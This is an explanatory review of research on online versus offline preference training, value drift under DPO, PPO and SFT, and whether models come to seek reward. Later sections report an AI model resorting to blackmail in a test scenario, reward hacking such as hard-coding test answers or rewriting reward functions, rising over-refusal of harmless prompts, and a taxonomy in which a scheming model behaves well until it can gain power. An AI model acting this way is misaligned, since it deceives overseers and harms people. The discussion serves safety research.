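Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used the IPO loss for both online and offline training, which removed PPO from the comparison. They used a preference model with 11 billion parameters in place of human raters to label four public datasets. The offline policies trained directly on these labels. For the online policies, they trained a smaller preference model on the same labels and used it to judge each policy's new responses.

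At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, the online policies generally beat a strong baseline more often than the offline ones did. Their peak win rates were also higher on all four datasets, with the clearest leads in summarisation and helpfulness. Both kinds of policy eventually over-optimised. The online policies did better even though their labels came from a smaller model that imitated the stand-in raters.

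The most informative test keeps the evaluator's labels the same. The researchers saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them offline. The pairs would have reproduced the online run exactly in their original order, but once shuffled they gave little improvement over ordinary offline training, except on the Chatbot Arena data, where the new policy came much closer to the online one. A little shuffling did no harm. Most of the benefit therefore disappeared when the pairs no longer matched what the policy was currently writing, even though the responses and labels hadn't changed.

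Better responses didn't help either. When the pairs came from a finished online policy, which wrote much better responses than the SFT model, offline training barely improved on the SFT model. Pairs with at least one response from the SFT model worked better, apparently because they were closer to what the policy wrote at the start of training.

The order of the pairs may matter most for small models and for losses that make one response more likely and another less likely. In Tang and colleagues' experiments with IPO, the difference between shuffled and online training shrank in larger policies on two of three tasks. When they replaced IPO with plain fine-tuning on the better response of each pair, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training.

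The study also found that the online policies' responses won more often than the offline policies' responses, even though the online policies were worse at ranking responses. When used as evaluators through their implicit rewards, the offline policies correctly ranked 60% to 70% of the pairs in the original dataset, while the online policies correctly ranked slightly fewer than half.

### One optimiser and one set of human labels

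Swamy and colleagues compared offline and online DPO with identical settings, training Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. The offline version trained on about 93,000 human preference pairs. For the online version, they first trained a reward model on the same pairs, starting from the same SFT model. The policy then generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became a new pair for DPO.

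In comparisons judged by GPT-4o, online DPO from the SFT model had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO with the same number of training steps. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, and improved it more than a second pass through the human pairs did. The reward model had learned only from pairs that this policy had already trained on, so the improvement required no new human labels. It didn't require continuous sampling either, because the policy wrote all its summaries before the round began.

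The researchers then considered six explanations.

One explanation is that fresh samples are valuable in themselves, as Tang and colleagues concluded. Swamy and colleagues object again that a reward model's labels add no information to the original pairs, and add that, given the reward model, one could in principle calculate the best policy without sampling from it. This theoretical argument does not rule out a benefit from fresh samples, because the shuffled pairs in the earlier study contained the same information as the ordered ones and still trained a worse policy.

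Another explanation is that offline DPO doesn't keep the policy close enough to the reference model on responses outside the dataset. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes, but they point out that both of their versions used the same regularisation, and they cite experiments in which adding a KL penalty to DPO didn't fully close the gap. The shared regularisation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same formula may keep the policy closer to the reference model when the training pairs resemble the policy's own outputs.

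Fresh samples might also make a good policy easier to find, even if they add no information. To test this, the researchers added posts from the SFT dataset, which nearly tripled the number of pairs for online DPO but hardly changed the win rate.

A reward model might benefit more than a policy from varied data, and the human pairs came from many different models. The researchers therefore built a narrower dataset. The SFT model generated both summaries in each pair, and GPT-4o chose the better one. Online DPO still improved the policy already trained with offline DPO, but when it started from the SFT model, it only matched offline DPO.

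Swamy and colleagues find this match unsurprising, because the reward model was just relabelling the same kind of summaries. It may also be the best evidence in their paper for the importance of fresh samples. Once the offline pairs came from the SFT model itself, adding a separate reward model gave no advantage in the first round. (GPT-4o both labelled the pairs and judged the final summaries, which may have favoured offline DPO.)

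The next explanation is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses. The researchers compared a separate reward model, DPO's implicit reward, and a version of the implicit reward without the reference model. The separate reward model was the most accurate on held-out human pairs, and DPO's implicit reward was the least. Each evaluator then picked the best of N summaries from the same policy, and when N was large, the win rates ranked in the same order. Since all three chose from the same policy's summaries, this difference must come from the evaluators. The comparison doesn't show why evaluators with the same starting model and training data differ, but one possible reason is that implicit rewards are sensitive to exact wording.

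Earlier results cover the two mixed cells of the table. Lin and colleagues' policy improved a little when its own implicit reward ranked fresh responses, and more when a separate reward model ranked them. Fisch and colleagues' reward model distillation, which used a fixed set of responses, only slightly outperformed DPO on ordinary dialogue data. More recently, *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that a separate preference model judged a policy's generated responses more accurately than an implicit one did. The experiments differ too much to combine their numbers, but together they suggest that a reward model helps most when it scores the policy's current responses.

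### A simple evaluator as a shortcut

Swamy and colleagues favour the sixth explanation, that a reward model narrows the search to policies that are optimal for some simple rule. This hypothesis depends on a gap between generation and verification, meaning that judging a summary is simpler than writing one.

Suppose a policy either praises or criticises each of 1,000 poems, which it can do in 2^1000 ways. Suppose also that the raters follow one of four rules: praise everything, praise nothing, praise only poems that rhyme, or praise only poems that don't. A learner that knows these are the only options can work out all 1,000 answers by comparing praise with criticism for one rhyming poem and one unrhymed poem. A learner that considered every possible policy would need a comparison for each poem. The real difference between using a reward model and using DPO is much smaller, because a network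 trained by DPO also generalises from one poem to another.

The researchers first checked whether judging summaries is simple. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of N summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better.

They then tested two tasks where the gap should disappear. In one, the model wrote summaries of at most two words, so writing was nearly as simple as judging. Online DPO improved the offline policy by about one point at most. In the other, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written reference summary appears, in order, in the model's summary. An evaluator would need to know the reference text to apply this rule, and a model that knew the text could write it out. Online DPO didn't improve the policy on this task. An extra pass of offline DPO improved it slightly, so the policy hadn't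 reached its limit.

Both results fit the hypothesis, but other explanations predict them too. A two-word summary leaves the policy little room to drift from the stored pairs, so fresh samples should matter less. A reward model that can't learn the ROUGE-L rule is a poor evaluator, so we wouldn't expect it to help. The hypothesis also predicts that the gap will vanish with unlimited data. In the experiments, the gap stayed roughly constant as the researchers varied the amount of data, which they take as a sign that even the full dataset is too small.

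### A model that can judge but not write

One version of this argument is that DPO's implicit reward is a worse judge because the same network also has to learn to write good responses. Razin and colleagues tested this with the problem of finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is quick, but no known method finds one quickly in every graph.

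They trained Pythia-1B on pairs in which the chosen response was a valid cycle and the rejected one was an invalid ordering of the same points. On new graphs, the implicit reward ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly, slightly more than the explicit reward model's 98.0%. But the policy behind the implicit reward never produced a valid cycle when asked for one, even for the graphs it had trained on.

This is possible because the implicit reward depends on how much a response's probability has changed, not on how high it is. Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward can score every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one while the policy's chance of answering correctly grows by at most a factor of exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. A model that started with one correct answer in a trillion attempts could learn to rank every correct response above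 every incorrect one and still answer correctly only about once in 45 million attempts.

The experiment refutes the claim that an implicit reward must learn to generate before it can judge. It also undermines part of Swamy and colleagues' account, since they attribute the lower accuracy of implicit rewards on held-out pairs to the difficulty of learning a generator. Learning to judge through an implicit reward may still sometimes take more data.

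Razin and colleagues say themselves that a gap between generation and verification may still explain why RLHF produces better policies than DPO. Their own model is an extreme case of this gap, since it had learned which routes were right without learning to write one. A separate reward model probably wouldn't have helped it, though, because reinforcement learning can reinforce correct answers only if the policy sometimes produces them, however accurate the reward model is.

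### How sampling can change what a model prefers

All these experiments measure quality, but the choice of samples can also affect which responses a policy favours. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses this effect mathematically for IPO. The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(w/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Here w is the response's average chance of beating a response drawn from the sampled set.

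Suppose raters prefer the gushing review to the mixed one 55% of the time and to the list of faults 60% of the time, but prefer the mixed review to the list 90% of the time. The reference model gives all three the same probability, and β is 0.1.

| Sampled responses | Gushing review's w | Mixed review's w | Resulting policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% lists of faults, 10% of each other kind | 0.585 | 0.815 | Mixed review 10 times as likely as the gushing one |
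| 10% lists of faults, 45% of each other kind | 0.533 | 0.518 | Gushing review 1.2 times as likely as the mixed one |

The raters' opinions are the same in both rows. A policy that moves from listing faults towards praise would shift its own samples from the first row towards the second, and the review it favours could change as a result. This reversal is possible because the raters don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula, which would rule it out.

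Repeated rounds can also exaggerate a mild preference. Suppose the only two responses are praise and criticism, and raters prefer praise 60% of the time. Starting from equal probabilities with β = 0.1, one round of IPO raises the probability of praise to 73%. If the reference model stays fixed, it remains at 73% however many rounds follow. If each round uses the latest policy as its reference model, the probability reaches 99.3% after five rounds and continues towards 100%. When preferences are circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the policy may never converge.

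Chen and colleagues find similar behaviour in DPO. Keeping a fixed reference model, mixing in older responses and using a heavier KL penalty all make training more stable. Their experiments simulate the process using preference tables for four responses, derived from NVIDIA's ratings, rather than train a language model. The results show that fresh samples could strengthen a preference for praise even with no reward model to introduce errors, but not how often this happens in practice.

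### What recent open models use

Recent open models often combine DPO with reinforcement learning. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares models at successive stages of training, the developers of OLMo 2 7B used SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. For Apertus 1.5 8B, the order was SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage. One experimental version of OLMo 3 was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

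Some developers do without preference training. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes SFT followed by reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO. A program can check the answer to every prompt in the reinforcement learning stage, so the developers did not train a reward model. They thought a reward model's errors might dominate the training signal. DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5, by contrast, use learned evaluators during reinforcement learning.

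The DPO data in these recipes is sometimes on-policy. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that Ai2 built OLMo 2's DPO pairs on-policy for its own SFT model. Other models in the study were then trained on the same pairs, which were off-policy for them. Two models with the same DPO data and settings can therefore differ in how closely the data matches what they write.

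The report on *Apertus 1.5* (2026) measures what each training stage added. Reinforcement learning produced most of the improvement in reasoning and following instructions, and it cut the 70-billion-parameter model's average chat response from 367 to 253 tokens. Offline DPO then lengthened the average to 495 tokens. Across DPO and the final stage, which aligns the model with a charter, refusals of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones rose sharply. These stages used different data and had different aims, so the increase can't be attributed to the lack of a separate reward model.

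## Measured changes in the values a model expresses

Bhatia and colleagues studied which positions a model's responses take, whereas most comparisons of RLHF and DPO measure how good the responses are. They saved copies of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models throughout SFT and preference training and asked each copy the same 550 value questions to see when the models' expressed values changed and by how much.

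### Drift magnitude

GPT-4o's classification of an answer as supporting, neutral or opposed takes the form of three probabilities, which the researchers average over each topic. The drift magnitude is the change in one of these averages between two points in training:

drift magnitude = average probability of the stance afterwards − average probability before.

If a model's answers on immigration go from 30% supportive to 45%, the drift magnitude for support is 0.15, and the combined share of the other two stances must have fallen by 0.15.

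The classifier, GPT-4o, seems fairly reliable. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with its labels on 92% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same label for about 93% of 25,000 answers.

### What ordinary preference data changes

SFT set most of the models' positions. The shifts described earlier, towards neutrality with WildChat and towards support with Alpaca, mirror the training data. Among WildChat conversations related to the test topics, 72.3% were neutral, while 67% of the related items in Alpaca were supportive. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat items, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. Bhatia and colleagues trace the refusals to GPT-3.5, which generated the replies. OpenAI had already trained that model with RLHF, so some of what these models learned from SFT may have come from an earlier reward model.

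The researchers then took the 3-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on WildChat and trained it on UltraFeedback with PPO, DPO or SimPO. The table gives the drift magnitudes for support and opposition. Neutral answers became less common in all nine cases.

| Topic | PPO, support | PPO, oppose | DPO, support | DPO, oppose | SimPO, support | SimPO, oppose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
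| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.01 | +0.07 | +0.06 | +0.11 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | 0.00 | +0.02 | +0.10 | +0.18 | −0.01 |
| Climate change action | +0.20 | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.10 | +0.27 | −0.03 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal, which is reasonable for abortion. On climate change, however, PPO's shift of 0.20 and SimPO's of 0.27 were larger than the 0.15 by which SFT on Alpaca raised support for immigration. PPO and SimPO turned neutral answers into supportive ones, while DPO turned a smaller number into opposed ones. SimPO produced a larger shift than PPO without using a reward model, so a reward model's inherited leanings might explain PPO's shift but not SimPO's.

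The researchers attribute the generally small changes to how seldom the two responses in a pair differ in values. They classified the stances of chosen and rejected responses in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF and found very little difference in most pairs. If both responses favour immigration and the rater picks the clearer one, training on that label rewards clarity without favouring any stance on immigration.

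Some preference datasets and measures give a different result. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, followed the open model Olmo 3 7B Instruct through its training stages and found that safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO. A longer account of the work, *Where do LLM values come from*, reports that SFT and DPO changed values more than the reinforcement learning that followed. Sun and colleagues could also predict which values DPO would change, without running it, by comparing the model's internal activations on the chosen and rejected responses. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual changes. So preference pairs can contain information about values even when they are about something else.

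### Pairs that disagree about values

Bhatia and colleagues built their own preference pairs to test what each method does when the labels clearly favour one side. They took 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF and had a large Qwen model write two answers to each, one supporting a position and one opposing it. One version of the dataset always labels the supporting answer as chosen, and the other always labels the opposing answer as chosen. They trained models on the same pairs with PPO (through a reward model), DPO and SimPO.

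On immigration, starting from the WildChat version of Llama, when the labels favoured support, PPO changed support by 0.00, DPO raised it by 0.53 and SimPO raised it by 0.15. When the labels favoured opposition, PPO lowered support by 0.02, while DPO raised opposition by 0.46 and SimPO raised it by 0.02. The paper's text gives the 0.46 as a change in support, but its full results list it under opposition.

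The paper's results across all 11 topics are less clear-cut than those for immigration. The next table shows the average change, across all topics, in the probability of whichever stance the labels favoured.

| Starting model | Labels favour | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, SFT on WildChat | Support | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Llama, SFT on WildChat | Opposition | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
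| Qwen, SFT on WildChat | Support | −0.02 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Qwen, SFT on WildChat | Opposition | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Llama, SFT on Alpaca | Support | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Llama, SFT on Alpaca | Opposition | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that PPO largely preserves the values learned during SFT, but the last row contradicts this. With an Alpaca start and labels favouring opposition, PPO moved the model further than DPO did, and on immigration it cut support by 0.35, compared with 0.18 for DPO. However, the paper gives exactly the same drift magnitudes for Qwen with an Alpaca start, so one of the two sets is presumably a copying mistake, and it isn't clear which model the numbers belong to.

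The researchers also conclude that DPO strongly amplifies a stance the model already leans towards but moves it only partway in the other direction. Qwen's results fit this conclusion, but Llama's don't, because DPO moved Llama slightly further towards opposition than towards support and raised its opposition on abortion by 0.90. The researchers explain the pattern by saying that DPO's training signal is strongest when the SFT model already gives the chosen response a high probability. However, every pair starts training with the same weight of 0.5, regardless of how probable its responses are.

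Where the pattern does hold, arithmetic could account for some of it, because the same multiplication of the odds can add fewer percentage points to a stance that starts out rare. Suppose training multiplies the odds of a stance by 10. A stance that starts at 40% rises to 87%, a gain of 47 points, while one that starts at 5% rises to 34%, a gain of 29.

### The evaluator, the KL penalty and the learning rate

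Bhatia and colleagues credit the KL penalty, rather than the separate reward model, with protecting the model's existing values in the PPO runs with a WildChat start. When they weakened the penalty, PPO's drifts became larger. If they are right, the protection comes from a setting that anyone training a model can change. DPO's derivation starts from the same penalty, but labels as one-sided as the ones in this study largely disable it.

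The penalty can't be the whole explanation either. Its coefficient was 0.05, which only weakly constrains the closed-form optimum. If the reward model scored opposing answers just half a point above neutral ones, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of opposing answers relative to neutral ones by exp(0.5/0.05), or about 22,000. The policy hardly moved, so it was probably far from its optimum, unless the reward model barely distinguished the two stances. PPO raised support for climate action by 0.20 on UltraFeedback, but by only 0.05 when every label favoured supporting it. The UltraFeedback run was more than six times as long, so the shorter run may have ended too soon.

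The methods also differed in learning rate, which was 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO and SimPO. Like DPO, SimPO has no reward model and trains on stored responses, but it used the same learning rate as PPO. It moved the models much less than DPO did, even though it has no KL penalty. This suggests that DPO's large drifts are partly due to its learning rate, though SimPO's loss differs in other ways too, and the same learning rate can have different effects under different losses.

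Sampling may explain why PPO's results depended so much on the starting model, though the study didn't test this. PPO can reinforce an opposing answer only if the policy writes one. A model that has learned from WildChat to decline such questions will seldom write one, whereas a model trained on Alpaca takes sides more often, which gives PPO more opposing answers to reinforce. DPO trains on the stored opposing answers whether or not the policy would produce them.

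The methods were not matched on how far they moved from the reference model, so the experiment can't isolate the evaluator's effect. Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training at equal KL divergence, and stances could be compared the same way. It would also help to include policies trained with reward model distillation. If their stances differed from those of DPO policies at the same KL divergence, the evaluator would be the likely cause.

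Bhatia and colleagues write that a smaller β in DPO produces less drift because the model stays closer to the reference model. This reverses the usual reading, in which a smaller β lets the policy move further, and is the opposite of what they report for PPO's coefficient. As confirmation, they cite an experiment that varies β and plots the share of supporting answers on three topics. Such a plot could show that drift shrank but not why, because it doesn't measure distance from the reference model.

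If drift did shrink, slower training is a more plausible reason. Every label for a pair agrees in this dataset, so β does not affect the policy that training moves towards. But the size of DPO's first updates is proportional to β, so a short run with a small β might change the model less. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each update, would cancel much of this effect.

### Supervised fine-tuning in Gemini

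The finding that SFT sets most of a model's values comes from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports something similar for much larger models in *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026). The team applied only Gemini's usual SFT to the pretrained base models of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the resulting models with the finished ones, which had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

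The comparison covered behaviour as well as opinions:

- In single-prompt dilemmas, an automated grader recorded how often the model made the wrong decision and how often it showed awareness of being tested.
- Safety tests measured how often it refused harmless requests that looked harmful, and how often it answered harmful ones unsafely.
- A programming task asked the model to speed up an algorithm, with a timing script that it couldn't edit, and a grader looked for cheating.
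- Graders also searched the models' thoughts and responses to 50,000 anonymised user prompts for particular behaviours.

The SFT-only and finished models were very similar across these tests, which surprised the researchers. They warn against extending this finding to other model families and say it may not hold for future versions of Gemini. They also expect many of the behaviours flagged in the user prompts to be false alarms. The comparison treats all training after SFT as one block, so it doesn't separate the effects of learned reward models from those of other kinds of reinforcement learning. It also can't rule out that later training could change these properties if a developer designed it to.

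A follow-up complicates the idea that SFT is an alternative to evaluators as a source of values. Google DeepMind trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data, varying only which model wrote the responses. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them, the trained model still resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario and still doubted that the year was 2026. Both traits largely disappeared with Olmo's original responses, which came from two other models, and with responses from Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1.

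Gemini's or Olmo's response involved role-play for about 5% of the prompts. Using Olmo's responses for those prompts and Gemini's for the rest removed the blackmail, but deleting those prompts had almost no effect.

SFT can pass on behaviour that the model writing the responses acquired elsewhere. The DeepMind researchers note that if a developer gives that model a trait, for example through reinforcement learning, the trait becomes easier to transfer to later models. A reward model used on one generation could therefore affect the values of the next, even if the next never trains against one. In a study that starts from the later model, this influence would look like an effect of SFT.

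### Differences inside the models

Two models can give similar answers through different internal processes. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal activations of three small models before and after training on UltraFeedback with six methods: PPO, GRPO, DPO, SimPO, KTO and ORPO. KTO learns from single responses marked as desirable or undesirable, and ORPO adds a preference term to SFT and needs no reference model.

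The main tool was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's hidden states. For each preference pair, the probe used the difference between two hidden states to predict which response was chosen. The table gives its accuracy at the layer where it did best.

| Model | Before | PPO | SimPO | DPO | ORPO | GRPO | KTO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM3 3B | 76.6% | 76.6% | 76.6% | 76.7% | 76.9% | 81.8% | 92.2% |
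| Llama 3.2 3B | 84.4% | 84.7% | 84.6% | 80.3% | 78.6% | 94.6% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 89.0% | 89.0% | 89.1% | 84.7% | 85.4% | 94.8% | 97.0% |

Whether a method uses reinforcement learning does not by itself explain its effect on accuracy. PPO and SimPO both left accuracy unchanged, although only PPO uses reinforcement learning. GRPO, which is closely related to PPO, raised accuracy in all three models. DPO lowered it by about four points in two models and did not change it in the third.

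Sinha and colleagues also trained crosscoders, networks that describe two models' activations with a common set of features, to see which features survive training. Most of the original features survived under every method. DPO tended to rotate shared features, so that they pointed in a different direction afterwards, while ORPO weakened many of them. ORPO also damaged Llama, whose score on a general chat benchmark fell from 6.33 to 2.12. The crosscoder results are hard to rely on because around 95% of the features were inactive by the end of training.

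The comparison between methods also has problems. PPO used a KL penalty, but GRPO did not. The probes for each method used pairs from the UltraFeedback variant that suited it, so KTO's high accuracy may partly reflect different test pairs. The researchers attribute KTO's result to its heavier weighting of undesirable responses, but they set the weights for desirable and undesirable responses to be equal.

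In the probe experiment, PPO changed the probe's accuracy less than DPO did, even though its learning rate was six times DPO's. A low learning rate may therefore not be the only reason for PPO's small effect in the stance experiment, although the probe runs were short and trained only a small set of added weights.

Sinha and colleagues say that their evidence is diagnostic and doesn't establish which components cause a behaviour. A probe detects whether a model's activations distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones. This is also different from measuring the model's values, because a model can make that distinction without acting on it.

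### From a stance to a goal

A change of 0.53 in support for immigration is a large change in what a model writes, but it is much weaker evidence of what the model would try to bring about. The training pairs and test questions in Bhatia and colleagues' experiment covered the same 11 topics and called for the same kind of answer, so a model could do well by learning to write supportive paragraphs about immigration. In both versions of the dataset, DPO generally moved the models towards the stance labelled as preferred. We would expect this result whether the model had learned a habit of wording, a sincere position or a wish to score well.

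The classification also ignores the reasons for a stance. Bhatia and colleagues point out that it treats economic and cultural opposition to immigration as the same. On some topics, it may even get the direction of a stance wrong. After DPO on pairs that favoured answers opposing racism, the share of answers classified as supporting racism rose by 0.18 in Llama and 0.17 in Qwen. It seems more likely that GPT-4o sometimes counted an answer in favour of fighting racism as supporting "the topic" than that the training increased support for racism.

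Better evidence would come from tasks where the stance should matter but nobody asks about it. A model that valued lower immigration might give worse help with a visa application, or leave out the strongest points when drafting a speech in favour of immigration. None of the stance experiments included such a task.

In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) checked whether training a model on opinions changes its behaviour elsewhere. They turned American survey answers into preference pairs for 13 demographic groups, such as Republicans or people on low incomes, with each group's most common answer as the chosen one. They trained four models on these pairs with DPO, or with SFT on the chosen answers alone.

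On new questions where the groups disagreed, the untrained models favoured the target group's answer 29.1% of the time. SFT raised this to 37.7% and DPO to 40.6%. Training also changed the models' sycophancy on prompts that were unrelated to the surveys and gave no hint of the user's background. These included factual questions and posts by people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. The changes depended on the group and often went in opposite directions, so a model could become less flattering in style while deferring more on substance. DPO caused less of the clearly harmful kind of change than SFT. Zhao and colleagues didn't test a separate reward model.

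Side effects like these are evidence that training on opinions can alter behaviour in unfamiliar situations, which survey answers alone can't show, but they don't show that the model has a goal. The blackmail in the Gemini experiments looks much more like the pursuit of an outcome, but it may have a more mundane explanation. The DeepMind researchers think that Gemini blackmails because it is prone to role-play, and that the trained model picked up this tendency.

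## Whether a model comes to pursue its evaluator's approval

A model can earn approval without pursuing it, so we need to know what it does when it can't both do the task and win approval. A reward-seeker is a model that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. The praising model would look like a reward-seeker if it dropped its compliments on learning that the grader deducted points for them, and resumed them when the grader rewarded them again. The definition concerns only the model's choices, so a reward-seeker needn't contain an explicit representation of reward.

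### Whether reward becomes the aim

An influential argument from 2022 holds that reinforcement learning does not, in general, produce reward-seekers. It is about algorithms such as PPO, and it has three premises:

1. A reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to change the policy's weights.
2. The change strengthens whatever computations produced the rewarded response.
3. Many different computations can produce the same response, and most of them have nothing to do with reward.

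It follows that a policy will come to pursue reward only if thoughts about reward were already helping to produce its responses. When a gushing review scores highly, the update might strengthen the policy's tendency to find an image to compliment or to end on an encouraging note. It strengthens the tendency to work out what the grader wants only if the policy was doing that when it wrote the review.

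Training keeps whatever scores well, including models that pursue something that always accompanies reward, so it need not eventually produce a model that wants to score well. If an agent is rewarded only for reaching a red object, training favours seeking red objects just as much as seeking reward. Similarly, people mostly want things other than reproductive success, even though evolution selected for it.

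Another objection is based on theorems showing that reinforcement learning finds the policy with the highest reward. Those theorems assume that the agent explores far more thoroughly than any language model does in training. Critics also point out that a simple training algorithm can produce a network that itself plans ahead, and such a network could plan for reward. This shows that reward-seeking is possible under PPO, which is consistent with the argument.

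The argument's weak point is its original assumption that an agent would acquire other aims before it learned what reward was. That may be true of a robot that starts with no prior training, but before preference training begins, a language model has already processed text about reinforcement learning and about AI systems that seek reward. Thoughts about reward could therefore contribute to its responses from the first update, and training could strengthen them. The model might also have learned from this text that clever AI systems seek reward, and behave the same way.

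The argument shows that reward-seeking isn't automatic, but not how likely it is in language models. Examples of "reward hacking" don't settle this, because the term covers both finding an unintended way to do well on a task, such as hard-coding the answers to a programming test, and pursuing the reward itself, as when a model rewrites its own reward function. The well-known cases in deployed models are mostly of the first kind.

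A model's written reasoning is also ambiguous. A model that writes "To get a higher reward, I should do this" may be loosely saying "to do well", repeating a phrase from pretraining text, seeking reward as a means to some other goal, or seeking reward for its own sake.

### A toy model of how reward-seeking could spread

*Physics of RL* offers a simple mathematical model of when reasoning about reward should take over. Each response either involves such reasoning or doesn't. If p is the share that does, R is the average reward of those responses and L is the average reward of the rest, then

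expected reward = p × R + (1 − p) × L.

Gradient ascent on this expression raises the log-odds of reasoning about reward at a rate proportional to p(1 − p)(R − L). Suppose R is 0.8 and L is 0.5. The rate is then about 0.003 at p = 1% and 0.075 at p = 50%, about 25 times as high. Reward-seeking therefore grows slowly at first. Meanwhile, training on the other 99% of responses improves the policy's ordinary habits, which raises L. If L reaches R, training stops favouring reward-seeking.

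Training on more kinds of task can affect whether a model comes to pursue its evaluator's approval. Habits learned from reviewing poems may be of little use in writing code, whereas working out what the grader wants could help with both. If reasoning about reward carries over between tasks better than task-specific habits do, each new kind of task strengthens it further. In the simulations, the rarer this reasoning was at the start, the more kinds of task were needed to make it dominant, and the relationship was roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

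These results depend heavily on the assumptions, chiefly that reasoning about reward gives an initial advantage and carries over well between tasks. Other skills carry over too. One commenter noted that arithmetic is useful in many tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The post proposes testing its model on real language models by first using SFT to make reasoning about reward more common, then running reinforcement learning on one task and on many. It also reports that its author and colleagues have seen such reasoning emerge in real training without anyone deliberately introducing it.

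The starting point also matters in other toy models. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it tries first.

### Agents that aim at a grader's verdict

A separate argument concerns agents that already have a grader's verdict as their main or only aim. According to this argument, nobody should design such an agent, because any realistic grader will overrate some plans. An agent that aims only for a high rating has as much reason to look for those plans as for good ones. The more plans it considers, the more likely the highest-rated one owes its rating to an error. A better grader makes fewer errors, but the agent will still look for them.

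The argument applies only to a policy that wants its reviews to score well, so it is not an objection to using a grader in training. A trainer could use a reward model to produce a policy that wants poets to improve, and that policy would have no reason to write a review that fooled the reward model but taught the poet nothing. The same reward model could also produce a policy that wants high scores. The argument still applies to that policy after deployment, when the reward model is gone, if the policy still chooses its words by estimating how the reward model would have scored them.

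The argument also does not apply to every agent that weighs up its options. Someone who picks the most enjoyable of five outings uses a judgement to make the choice. They would be in the same position as the grader-driven agent only if they wanted the favourable judgement itself, whether or not the outing was fun.

Critics reply that a policy that pursues a value directly has much the same weakness. Suppose the raters reward reviews that leave poets happier, and the policy learns to value happy poets instead of better poems. It will still look for ways to make poets happy that its trainers would regard as mistakes, such as telling a poet to print a weak collection, even though it has no grader to fool.

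Defenders answer that a policy with a direct aim needs only the right aim, while a grader-driven policy also needs a grader that can withstand any exploit the policy devises. A policy that wants better poems would try to correct its own errors about what makes a poem good, whereas a grader-driven policy would want to exploit the grader's errors. Critics reply that both requirements come from the same difficulty, because a trainer who can't distinguish helpful reviews from pleasing ones can't instil the right aim either.

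Critics also say the argument works best against simple graders that never change. A trainer can update a grader and have it mark down plans that look suspicious. And a grader-driven agent is easier to redirect, which is useful if people haven't yet decided what they want.

The critics are right that the argument doesn't show which design would be safer in practice. But the difference in motives still helps predict behaviour, because only the policy that seeks the grader's approval should change its reviews when it learns that the grader's tastes have changed.

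### Different motives can produce the same behaviour in training

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* examines which motives training favours, using a "behavioural selection model". In this model, a motive gains influence over a policy if it causes behaviour that leads training to strengthen that motive. Three broad families of motive can do as well as possible by this criterion.

| Motive | Why the model praises poems in training | What it might do after deployment |
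| --- | --- | --- |
| Fitness-seeking: wants reward, or something closely tied to being selected | Praise scores well | Whatever it expects to score well, perhaps acting as if it were still in training |
| Scheming: wants something else in the long term and needs influence to get it | Praise protects it from being changed or rejected | Behave well until it has a good chance to gain power |
| A mixture of narrower motives and habits | It likes to compliment images and agree with users | Much the same in familiar situations, and hard to predict elsewhere |

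All three models praise the poem, so we can't tell from their behaviour in training which one we have. We have to rely on other considerations, which conflict. Fitness-seeking and scheming are simple in that one goal covers every situation. But a schemer has to work out each time that praise serves its distant goal, and Redwood Research suggests that training might remove reasoning that the model doesn't need. Narrow habits are quicker to apply but less useful on new tasks. Some researchers argue that scheming is likely because so many long-term goals would lead to it, but the number of such goals is weak evidence unless we know which ones neural networks tend to learn.

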